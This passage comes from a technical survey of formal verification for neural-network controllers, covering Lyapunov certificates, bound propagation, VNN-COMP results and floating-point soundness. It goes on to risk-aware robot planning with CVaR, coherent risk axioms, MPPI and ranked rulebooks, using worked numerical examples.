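3. A search looks for counterexamples. It starts from random states, follows the gradient of $V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k)$ uphill, and moves any state that strays outside the region back in. States where $V$ fails to fall join the training set.
4. Both networks train together on the enlarged set, with a new search every ten passes.
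5. The verifier checks the result. If it finds violations, they join the training set too, and the loop returns to step 3.

A well-chosen certificate design leaves the verifier less to do. Ledesma Martin and Pauli get their best pendulum results from $V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2$, where the goal is at zero and $G$ is a network whose layers guarantee that it stretches every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$. It follows that

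$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\nu^2\|x\|^2,$$

so $V$ is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere whatever the training does. Only the decrease of $V$ remains to check. On the pendulum, this design passed its first verification in all five runs, while an ordinary network with an added norm term needed nine rounds on average.

The gradient search in step 3 is fast, but failing to find a fault doesn't prove that the certificate is correct. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on a nearly finished certificate with an error in one small region, for a two-joint robot arm. The leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, began with a gradient search and took 53 minutes to find the error. Vibecheck had not found it after an hour. The paper's own tool, Hyperlyve, examines the certificate piece by piece and found the error in 13 seconds.

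Researchers disagree about how often to run the full verifier. Yang, Dai and colleagues found gradient search good enough to guide training and ran the verifier only afterwards (*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, 2024). Yarbrough and colleagues run theirs in every round because it returns a counterexample from each faulty region. For an early certificate of a three-variable test system, their verifier returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

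### Bounds through one neuron

Most networks in this field use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron computes $z = \max(0,\, 2x-3)$ and the next layer computes $y = z - 2x$. The task is to prove that $y$ is negative for every $x$ from 1 to 3.

*Interval propagation* describes the input by its centre, 2, and its radius, 1. The weight and bias move the centre to $2 \times 2 - 3 = 1$, and the weight's absolute value multiplies the radius, giving 2. The value entering the neuron therefore lies in $[-1, 3]$. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $z$ lies in $[0, 3]$. Since $-2x$ lies in $[-6, -2]$, the sum $y$ lies in $[-6, 1]$.

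This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The true range of $y$ is $[-3, -2]$. The interval calculation allows $y = 1$ because it bounds $z$ and $-2x$ separately, ignoring that both depend on $x$. Reaching 1 would require both $z = 3$, which happens only at $x = 3$, and $-2x = -2$, which happens only at $x = 1$.

Cutting the input range in half solves the problem here. The same arithmetic gives $y$ in $[-4, -1]$ for $x$ in $[1, 2]$, and $y$ in $[-5, -1]$ for $x$ in $[2, 3]$. Both ranges are negative, so the proof is complete. *Branch and bound* automates this by accepting each box that passes and splitting each box that fails.

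*Linear bound propagation* instead keeps track of how $z$ depends on $x$. Between $-1$ and 3, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so $z \le 0.75\,(2x - 3 + 1) = 1.5x - 1.5$. This gives $y \le -0.5x - 1.5$, which is at most $-2$ on the whole range, so the proof needs no cuts. Over many layers and large boxes, these bounds also become loose, so the leading tools combine them with branch and bound.

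### What each kind of verifier can handle

A *satisfiability solver* takes a logical formula stating that some state in the region violates the condition, and either finds such a state or proves that none exists. The solvers used here, called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, accept sines, polynomials and other smooth functions. But they make little use of a network's layered structure, and Yang and colleagues observe that this has limited them to simple controllers.

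A *mixed-integer program* represents each ReLU exactly, with a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If $p$ is the value entering the neuron above, the constraints are

$$p = z - s, \qquad 0 \le z \le 3a, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1-a.$$

With $a = 1$, $s$ is zero and $z$ equals $p$. With $a = 0$, $z$ is zero and $p$ is negative or zero. The constants 3 and 1 come from the interval $[-1, 3]$. If the interval were entirely on one side of zero, the neuron would not need $a$. But with $n$ undecided neurons, the solver may have to check up to $2^n$ combinations.

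These programs also need a linear description of the machine's motion. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells and, in each cell, enclose the true motion between linear bounds. A proof that uses these bounds also holds for the true motion, but loose bounds can make the proof fail even when the controller is stable.

α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and runs many boxes in parallel on graphics processors. Yang and colleagues used it to recheck certificates that an earlier group, Wu and colleagues, had verified with mixed-integer programs. It took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a pole balanced on a cart, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically. On a pendulum, where start-up time dominated, it was slower.

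The comparison also exposed a bug in the earlier group's program, which had skipped parts of the region for the aircraft. With the bug fixed, the group's training method no longer produced a controller that passed.

Hyperlyve relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. The network's neurons divide the state space into polyhedra, and $V$ is linear within each one. If $V$ is positive at a polyhedron's corners, it is positive throughout. To check that $V$ falls, the tool only needs to bound the machine's motion, because the gradient of $V$ is constant within each polyhedron and known exactly. But the number of polyhedra can grow very quickly. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU certificate is positive away from the goal is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

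| Verifier | What it handles well | Main limit | Most state variables with a network controller, in the studies described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver | Smooth functions of many kinds | Large or deeply nested formulas | 2 |
| Mixed-integer program | ReLU networks, exactly | Number of undecided neurons; needs linear bounds on the motion | 4 |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | General networks and motions | Number of boxes in high dimensions | 8 |
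| Exact enumeration of ReLU pieces | ReLU certificates with smooth motion | Number of pieces | 4 |

### From the full state to sensor readings

Before 2024, verified network controllers generally had access to the exact state of the machine. That year, Yang and colleagues produced the first network controller that received only sensor readings and had a formal stability proof. They also changed the condition the verifier checks, which made the certified sets larger.

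The older method proved that $V$ falls everywhere in a box and then took the largest sublevel set inside it. Yang and colleagues show that this set can be needlessly small, using the example of a robot in a plane that follows $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$, with $V = \|x\|^2$ and a square box from $-1$ to 1 on both axes. The largest sublevel set that fits inside is a disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the square. But the robot moves straight towards the centre from anywhere in the square, so even if it starts in a corner, it stays inside and reaches the goal.

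Their condition requires each state in the box $\mathcal{B}$ to satisfy one of two alternatives:

$$\bigl(V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_k) \ \text{ and }\ x_{k+1} \in \mathcal{B}\bigr) \quad \text{or} \quad V(x_k) \ge \rho.$$

Here $\kappa > 0$ sets the rate of decrease and $\rho$ is a chosen level. The certified set consists of the states in the box with $V < \rho$. The successor of any state in this set has a lower $V$ and is still in the box, so it is in the set too. In the example, the certified set is the entire square for any $\rho$ above 2.

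The improvement matters more in higher dimensions, where a ball fills less of the box around it. The same example would go from 8% of the box to all of it with six state variables, and from 1.6% to all of it with eight. Under the new condition, the verifier also doesn't have to prove anything about states with $V \ge \rho$. This exemption was decisive for the planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Under the old condition, gradient search kept finding counterexamples, and training never produced a candidate worth verifying.

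A controller that receives only sensor readings needs an *observer*, which estimates the state from them. Yang and colleagues train a network as the observer too, and include the estimation error in the state that the certificate covers. In one of their examples, a drone holds a height of one metre above flat ground using the distances along six lidar rays. Four variables describe the drone and four describe the errors in its estimates, so the verifier has to search eight dimensions, which took 8.9 hours.

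The proof shows that the estimate and the drone both converge, even from a wrong initial estimate, if the lidar measures perfectly and the drone moves exactly as modelled. It does not cover continuing sensor noise or gusts, so a real sensor would require a further proof that allows for a bounded disturbance.

### Training on the bounds themselves

Gradient search improves a network at individual states, but the verifier computes bounds over boxes of states. A network can therefore behave well everywhere and still be slow to verify because its bounds are loose. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train the network on these bounds directly. Linear bound propagation is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to reduce the largest violation the bounds allow in each box.

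One bound over the whole region would be too loose to learn from, so the method starts with tens of thousands of boxes. After each pass over the data, it halves every box that still fails, along whichever axis lowers the loss most. For the drone with lidar, training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20.4 million, of which 94% passed without further cuts. α,β-CROWN then examined 2.7 billion smaller boxes to finish the proof. An extra penalty stops the certified set from shrinking to almost nothing, which would otherwise be the easiest way to satisfy the conditions.

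The table gives results from Yang and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues for three of the systems both groups tested. The last column compares the newer certified set with the box the verifier searched.

| System | State variables | Verification time, Yang → Shi | Certified volume, Yang → Shi | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s → 1.8 s | 239 → 505 | 88% |
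| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 h → 49 s | 3.29 → 54.39 | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11% |

The shorter times depend on giving the verifier the boxes from training. Without them, verification took 144 seconds for the quadrotor with full state and had not finished after 12 hours for the lidar version. The times exclude training, which took 1.5 and 2 hours. The volumes are estimated by counting grid points, so they are not part of the proof.

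Volumes are hard to interpret across different dimensions. The lidar quadrotor's box has short sides and a volume of only about 0.001, so the certified set's volume of $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ is about a thousandth of the box. A box with that share of the volume would have sides 43% as long. In eight dimensions, a set with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each. Even with this improvement, a drone that starts at a random state in the box has only about one chance in 900 of being inside the certified set.

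The other starts may still succeed, because the true region of attraction may be much larger. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested their method only on low-dimensional systems and that verification may fail when there are too many state variables.

### Structured and exact certificates in 2026

Two papers from November 2026 improve the certificate and the verifier respectively, though neither exceeds eight state variables with a learned controller.

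Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six certificate designs on systems with two state variables. Their controllers have 177 parameters, and their network certificates have between 321 and 342. With a 15-minute limit per run, all six designs passed all five runs on the vehicle, while on the pendulum five designs always passed and one failed once. The certificate that limits stretching had the largest certified area on the pendulum, averaging 132, compared with 60 for a quadratic function.

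They then extended the checked region outwards, ring by ring, without retraining. The average area on the pendulum grew to 821, which shows how much the choice of box can limit the certified set. The ranking was different on the vehicle, where the quadratic function certified an area of 56 after extension and the best network only 24, so a more flexible certificate isn't always an advantage.

Shi and colleagues had certified 505 in the original pendulum box. Part of the difference from 132 arises because Ledesma Martin and Pauli still use the older condition, which requires the whole sublevel set to fit inside the box.

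Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve on 13 problems with two to ten state variables. Each tool had an hour to check each finished ReLU certificate. Hyperlyve verified all 13, α,β-CROWN verified eight and Vibecheck verified five. The comparison favours Hyperlyve because its own training loop had produced the certificates. The problems with five to ten variables model an epidemic spreading through a network and have no learned controller. The hardest problem with a learned controller was the robot arm, which has four state variables and a controller with four layers of 64 neurons. Hyperlyve verified its certificate in 143 seconds, and the other two tools ran out of time.

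The paper also states that Hyperlyve certifies the whole box it searches, and so a larger volume than its rivals. This goes too far. One of the test systems is

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2,$$

on a box that runs from $-10$ to 10 on both axes. From the corner $(10, 10)$, $x_1$ immediately leaves the box and climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. This system does converge from everywhere, but a certificate checked only inside the box proves it only for the largest sublevel set that fits there.

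### Barrier certificates and the verification competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on shared problems and equally priced hardware. In the 2025 report (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), the α,β-CROWN team describes a method that discards parts of boxes already proved safe. The team reported that the method more than halved the running time for Lyapunov certificates.

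*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of control problems. One of them, the Lyapunov set, has 80 problems about a single network with six inputs and 275 parameters, and allows less than half a minute for each. Every problem concerns a ring of states between two levels of $V$. The network comes from Shi and colleagues' training method, but a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion. A proof therefore holds only for this approximation, and engineers would need to bound its error before applying the result to a drone.

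The barrier benchmark, cersyve, has 12 networks with two to six inputs and about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters each. Each network combines a learned barrier function with the controller and a model of the machine. The verifier has to prove that the region marked safe contains no forbidden state and that no trajectory leaves it. These problems cover the whole bounded state space, while most others in the competition concern small changes to one image or other input.

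In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck settled 92%, and PyRAT, in third place, settled 79%. The Lyapunov and barrier sets account for only 92 of these problems, so the high overall rates are weak evidence of how well the tools check controllers. The robot arm on which both leading tools ran out of time is a more direct test.

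The competition also counts answers that are wrong or lack a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Vibecheck gave none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to output a proof with its verdict, which a separate program could check. Such a check would have caught an error like the skipped regions in the aircraft example.

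### The hole around the goal

Many verifiers leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal. $V$ is zero at the goal, so it cannot decrease there, and close to the goal it decreases so little that even a slightly loose bound prevents the verifier from confirming the decrease.

For the robot on the line, $V$ changes from $x^2$ to $0.81x^2$ in one step. Interval propagation over the box $[a, b]$, with $a \ge 0$, bounds the change by $0.81b^2 - a^2$, which is negative only if $a$ is more than $0.9b$. Covering the distances from 8 metres down to 1 centimetre takes 64 boxes, and each further factor of ten takes another 22. Any box that touches the goal has $a = 0$, so its bound is positive however small the box is. Tighter methods do better, but rounding errors eventually stop them too.

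Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within $10^{-6}$ of the goal from their check. They give the corresponding distance as about $10^{-4}$ for Fossil and $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet, two tools based on a satisfiability solver, and as 0.1 in rescaled units for a recent method that uses α,β-CROWN.

A check that leaves out this hole does not establish asymptotic stability, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge about their own results. Suppose the controller on the line has a small offset and brings the robot to rest one centimetre from its goal. $V$ still falls at every distance beyond one centimetre, so the controller passes a check that leaves out the two centimetres nearest the goal.

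In discrete time, a robot inside the hole could also jump out of it, so engineers must show that it stays within some slightly larger set. Together the two checks prove *practical stability*, which means that the robot gets close to its goal and stays close. For a delivery robot and a hole of a thousandth of a millimetre, the difference between this and converging exactly to the goal is immaterial. With a larger hole, engineers can often complete the proof by analysing a linear approximation of the robot around the goal.

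Barrier functions usually avoid this difficulty. At a resting point inside the safe set, $h$ is positive and doesn't change, while the barrier condition would allow it to decrease, so the inequality holds with a margin.

### Exact arithmetic and the deployed program

In the theorems, a network is a mathematical function of real numbers. The controller on a robot is a program that stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so its output can depend on the order of the operations. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries may order the operations differently.

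Rounding can also affect the verifier. If a bound is just above zero and the verifier rounds it to just below, the resulting proof is false. Well-designed verifiers prevent this by always rounding bounds outwards, so their proofs about the exact function are sound.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this protection is not enough. They show that a bound on the exact output need not bound the output of the deployed program. They tested several well-known verifiers and found that, for all of them, a specially constructed network could have a mathematically valid proof and still violate the proved property when it ran.

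These networks are a worst case, so the result does not imply that ordinary controllers behave this way. If engineers can bound the rounding error, they can treat it as one more disturbance. For the robot on the line, an error of at most a millionth of a metre per second in each command leaves it within a millionth of a metre of its goal. But someone has to prove that bound for the particular program, which a standard verifier does not do. The risk is greater when the network comes from a supplier the engineers have no reason to trust.

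VNN-COMP faces the same problem with reported counterexamples, because a state very close to the limit can violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Since 2026 the organisers have rerun every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but that they still depend on the software.

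Another response is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al., 2025) presents about 900 test problems written in C, so that a verifier has to reason about the rounded operations the code performs. The eight software verifiers tested solved 11% of the problems on average and gave wrong answers on about 3%. This approach addresses the objection directly, but current tools rarely succeed at it. Controllers with a few hundred parameters may be among the first practical cases. Even then, the proof assumes that the compiler and processor follow the same rules of arithmetic as the verifier.

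## What risk-aware planning and control promises

Where engineers have no useful bound on the disturbances, as on a crowded sidewalk, risk-aware planning starts from a forecast that gives each possible event a probability. It then assigns each candidate plan a single number that reflects how bad its worst outcomes would be. The planner either minimises this number or rejects plans whose number exceeds a limit.

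### Three measures of the tail

Let $Z$ be the uncertain cost of a plan and $\alpha$ the tail fraction, such as 5%. (Many papers label the same measure by its confidence level, here 95%.) *Value at risk* is the lowest cost that the plan exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

*Conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, has a convenient formula:

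$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_z \Bigl\{ z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z-z,\,0)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

The value at risk is a minimising $z$, and the second term adds the average excess above it. *Entropic value at risk* comes from the Chernoff inequality, a standard upper bound on tail probabilities:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{s>0}\ \tfrac{1}{s}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{sZ}]}{\alpha}.$$

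It is never smaller than CVaR, which in turn is never smaller than value at risk.

Suppose a robot can cross a busy station forecourt by two routes, with these invented costs and probabilities:

| Outcome | Cost | Along the wall | Through the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | $0 | 94% | 94% |
| Harmless bump | $100 | 5% | 3% |
| Damage | $2,000 | 0.9% | 2% |
| Injury | $50,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

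Both routes have a 6% chance of a collision. They also have the same value at risk at the 5% level, $100, because each costs something in 6% of crossings and more than $100 in at most 3%. The worst 5% of crossings along the wall are all those with injuries or damage, plus four of the five percentage points with bumps, so the CVaR is $(50 + 18 + 4)/0.05$, or $1,440. The CVaR of the route through the queue is $(500 + 40 + 2)/0.05$, or $10,840.

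A *chance constraint* requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. The constraint $P(Z > 0) \le \alpha$ is the same as $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le 0$, so any chance constraint on collisions accepts both routes or neither. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events but not for costs that vary in severity. A plain average also distinguishes these two routes, at $73 and $543, but in the earlier example it would have chosen the risky shortcut across the building site.

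The entropic measure gives about $26,700 for the route along the wall, 18 times the CVaR, because the exponential makes the one injury in a thousand dominate the result. The three measures are much closer together for normally distributed costs. At the 5% level, they equal the mean plus 1.64, 2.06 and 2.45 standard deviations respectively. So the choice of measure matters most when rare outcomes cost far more than common ones.

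### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone argue that engineers should choose a risk measure by the properties it satisfies. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes an owner deposit a sum $\rho(Z)$ to cover whatever costs the robot may cause. Four properties, which Artzner and colleagues set out for finance in 1999, make a measure *coherent*:

- **Monotonicity.** If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger deposit.
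- **Translation invariance.** $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$. A certain fee of $100 adds $100 to the deposit.
- **Positive homogeneity.** $\rho(bZ) = b\,\rho(Z)$ for $b \ge 0$. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

Value at risk is not subadditive. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance of a $10,000 accident. The value at risk at 5% is zero for each robot, because its chance of an accident is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.84%, so the value at risk of the pair is $10,000. An agency that used this measure would require nothing from two owners with one robot each, but $10,000 from one owner with both. The CVaR at 5% is $8,000 for each robot and $10,320 for the pair, which is less than the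 sum of $16,000.

Robotics papers often measure risk as the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance, which fails even monotonicity, the requirement that a controller whose cost is never higher should not be rated riskier. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely outcomes, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, because the outcome with a cost of 1 increases its variance. A robot that minimised this measure would therefore choose the second controller.

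Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. When costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum should equal the sum of their risks, and two plans with the same distribution of costs should count as equally risky. The mean, the worst case, CVaR and any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels satisfy all six axioms, and no other measure does.

Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to reject, whatever the application. Positive homogeneity is more debatable. Majumdar and Pavone defend it on the grounds that scaling costs only changes their units, but an operator with limited reserves may reasonably consider a doubled loss more than twice as bad. They question the two axioms about diversification for low-level tasks, such as keeping a humanoid's torso upright and looking at a target, because the robot cannot do either task without the other. The argument for the axioms also assumes that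 costs are in money, so someone must assign a monetary value to harms such as injury.

### The worst average over nearby forecasts

Every coherent measure can be written in a second way, its *dual form*:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[Z].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of probability distributions around the forecast $P$, and the risk is the highest average cost under any of them. For CVaR, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution in which each outcome is at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it is under $P$.

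At the 5% level, an adversary may therefore make any outcome up to 20 times as likely as forecast, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. Along the station wall, the adversary would raise the chance of injury from 0.1% to 2% and the chance of damage from 0.9% to 18%, and assign the remaining 80% to bumps. The average cost is then \$1,000 + \$360 + \$80 = \$1,440, which equals the CVaR. For the entropic measure, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions whose relative entropy from the forecast is at most $-\ln \alpha$.

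Minimising CVaR thus also protects against a forecast that understates the probability of bad outcomes. This protection doesn't cover outcomes to which the forecast assigns zero probability, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. If the forecast leaves out the possibility that a cyclist will come round the corner, no distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ includes it.

### One planning cycle

*RCSP* describes a planner for situations in which a command looks safe now but commits the robot to a gap that moving obstacles are about to close. Each cycle has five steps:

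1. The planner compares the latest sensor readings with several simple models of how each obstacle moves, such as standing still, keeping a constant speed, yielding or behaving aggressively. Models that predicted the readings well gain weight.
2. It samples a number of short futures, choosing a model for each in proportion to its weight.
3. It simulates every candidate velocity command in every sampled future and records the progress towards the goal and the greatest danger along the way.
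4. It scores each command by its average progress minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the CVaR of the danger.
5. It passes the command with the highest score through a safety filter, executes the result and starts again.

Suppose a robot approaches a doorway and samples ten futures for each of two actions. Going straight through gains 2 metres in all of them, with a danger score of 0 in eight futures, 0.6 in one and 1.0 in another. Slowing down gains 1.2 metres, with a danger score of 0.2 in one future and 0 in the rest. With a tail fraction of 20% and $\lambda = 2$, going through scores $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and slowing down scores $1.2 - 2 \times 0.1 = 1.0$, so the robot slows down. A planner that used the average danger would score going through at 1.68 and slowing down at 1.16, so the robot would go through.

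The experiments, all in simulation, show less clearly how much the tail score contributes. In 60 runs through narrow passages with moving obstacles, the full planner always reached its goal without a collision. A version that kept the filter but used the average danger instead of the tail score collided once. With the tail score but no filter, the robot collided in 47% of runs and ran out of time in another 35%. The filter therefore made far more difference than the choice between mean and CVaR. An imitation of the dynamic window approach, an established local planner, collided in every run, but it was built for the simulator and was not the maintained software.

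On DynaBARN, a public benchmark that other researchers designed, the maintained version of the same approach succeeded in 97% of runs, while the full RCSP planner succeeded in 80%. RCSP is also slow. In the narrow passages it took 0.54 seconds per decision, enough time for a robot at Dot's top speed to travel almost five metres.

### Predictive control with a limit on the tail

*Model predictive control* optimises a sequence of commands over a short horizon, applies only the first, and repeats the calculation from the new state. According to Akella and colleagues, stochastic versions minimise the average cost and limit the probability of breaking a constraint. A risk-aware version can minimise the tail cost, limit it, or do both.

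Suppose the robot must keep a certain clearance, and let $\ell_i(u)$ be the shortfall in sampled future $i$ under the command sequence $u$. The shortfall is negative when the robot has room to spare. With $N$ futures, the requirement that the CVaR be at most zero becomes

$$z + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \le 0, \qquad s_i \ge \ell_i(u) - z, \qquad s_i \ge 0,$$

where the solver chooses $z$ and the $s_i$ together with the commands. This is the earlier formula for CVaR with an average over samples in place of the expectation. If each $\ell_i$ is convex, so are the constraints, and standard solvers handle them efficiently. A chance constraint would generally need a yes-or-no variable for every future, which is much harder to solve. Obstacles usually destroy convexity anyway, because the robot can pass on either side, so practical planners often settle for approximations.

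A plan that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint at the same level. With 200 futures and a 5% tail, the chance constraint tolerates ten violations of any depth. The CVaR limit applies to the average of the ten worst futures, so a deep violation in one has to be offset by room to spare in the others. A plan that meets the limit can still collide in some futures. If the required clearance is zero, a plan with a 90-centimetre overlap in one future and 10 centimetres to spare in each of the next nine worst has a CVaR of zero, which meets the limit.

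### Sampling-based control and a margin for forecast errors

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) does not need convexity because it samples commands as well as futures. It adds random noise to the current command sequence to produce a thousand or more variants, simulates each and computes its cost $S$. Each variant gets a weight proportional to $e^{-S/\lambda}$, apart from a correction for how the variants were drawn. The weighted average becomes the new sequence, and the robot executes its first command. A risk-aware version adds a penalty to $S$ when the CVaR of the clearance shortfall exceeds a limit.

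The penalty is only as good as the predicted positions of the obstacles. Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR2-MPPI*, therefore use the highest CVaR over a *Wasserstein ball*, which for their experiments contains every distribution obtainable by moving the predicted positions an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Unlike the dual set of CVaR, this ball includes positions that the forecast left out. Finding the worst distribution for every simulated variant would take too long, but they prove a simple upper bound:

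$$\text{worst-case CVaR} \ \le\ \text{CVaR under the forecast} + \varepsilon/\alpha.$$

The bound holds because moving an obstacle by some distance changes the clearance by at most that distance. An average movement of $\varepsilon$ does the most harm when it is concentrated in the worst 5% of predictions, where it shifts each one by $20\varepsilon$. The correction therefore makes the robot keep an extra clearance of $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an $\varepsilon$ of 9.4 centimetres adds 1.88 metres.

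Beklaryan and colleagues ran 100 simulations per controller in each of two settings, a vehicle on a roundabout and a small drone flying among two others. The controllers reused old predictions between updates, so the forecasts were always somewhat wrong.

| Controller | Collisions, roundabout | Collisions, drone |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI without a risk term | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty on estimated collision probability | 24 | 95 |
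| Earlier CVaR version | 52 | 47 |
| Earlier CVaR version with the same extra clearance | 0 | 2 |
| New method without the correction | 67 | 37 |
| New method with the correction | 0 | 1 |

The extra clearance explains nearly all of the improvement, since adding it to the earlier CVaR controller worked almost as well. The new method was still more efficient, with an average task cost of 7.3 on the roundabout, compared with 9.9 for the earlier controller with the same clearance. The roundabout clearance was more than twice the length of the simulated vehicles, and it was the value that worked best in a preliminary search in the same scenario.

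These experiments also provide little evidence about CVaR itself, because each controller had only ten predicted positions per obstacle. Since 5% of ten is half a prediction, the estimated CVaR was the worst of the ten. In five flights with real drones, the new method had no collisions when it used the correction, but it collided in three flights without it. Zero collisions in five flights is still compatible with a collision rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

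### Ranked rules under uncertainty

A car has to avoid pedestrians, stay in its lane, keep traffic moving and spare its passengers sudden braking. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) ranks these requirements rather than adding them up, which would allow enough comfort to outweigh a collision. Each rule has a measure of violation, a risk measure $\rho$ and a threshold $\gamma$, and only the risk above the threshold, $\max\{\rho - \gamma, 0\}$, counts. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority.

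In a worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. The violation of the top rule is the square of the impact speed if the car hits someone. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% probability that a pedestrian steps out, and the violation is then 225. If it brakes gently, the violation falls to 175 but its probability rises to 1%, because some pedestrians take the braking as an invitation to cross. Braking hard or swerving by a metre avoids a collision but breaks lower-ranked rules.

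Keeping speed is the best choice under a chance constraint that tolerates a 0.1% risk of collision. Under a stricter constraint, the car brakes hard or swerves, depending on how much deviation from the lane the designer accepts. The CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes is 22.5 for keeping speed and 175 for braking gently. Gentle braking has the lower CVaR only when the tail fraction falls below about 0.13%. A planner that treated pedestrians as independent of the car would prefer gentle braking at any tail fraction.

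The example also shows that a ranking depends on which rules and outcomes the designer includes. The example has no oncoming traffic, so swerving carries no collision risk. In the Romanian incident that inspired it, a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) turns the ranking into a search algorithm and tests it on a simulated motorway merge. The algorithm evaluates each manoeuvre on 200 sampled five-second futures, in which other drivers may respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. It found a manoeuvre that met the limits for collisions, braking by the car behind and distance, and broke only the comfort rule. The search took 22 milliseconds, excluding the simulations, and made about 370 evaluations of candidate manoeuvres.

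The algorithm also reports a bound on how far its answer may be from the best one. The proof of this bound assumes exact CVaR values, but the merge test estimates them from samples. The test does not include a comparison with another planner or a collision rate. The limit on collisions is an average overlap of 1.5 centimetres over the worst 5% of futures, so a manoeuvre with a 15-centimetre overlap in one future out of 200 and none in the others would pass.

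### Consistent decisions over time

Applying CVaR to the total cost of a trip causes the time inconsistency mentioned earlier. Suppose a delivery is acceptable if the average lateness over the worst 5% of outcomes is at most zero. At the first junction, police will send the robot along one of two roads with equal probability. On one road, the robot arrives exactly on time. On the other, which has a drawbridge, it arrives 20 minutes early with probability 97.5% and 20 minutes late with probability 2.5%.

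At the junction, both roads are acceptable. On the drawbridge road, half of the worst 5% of arrivals are 20 minutes late and half are 20 minutes early, so their average delay is zero. From the depot, the chance of being late is 1.25%, and the rest of the worst 5% are punctual arrivals on the other road, so the average delay is 5 minutes. The planner therefore rejects a trip at the depot that it would accept at the junction, whichever road the trip followed. Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case and call such behaviour irrational.

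A risk measure is *time-consistent* if a plan that looks no riskier than another at every state the robot may reach next also looks no riskier now, given equal costs until then. *Dynamic* risk measures achieve this by working backwards, applying a one-step measure at each stage:

$$Z_0 + \rho_0\bigl(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \cdots)\bigr).$$

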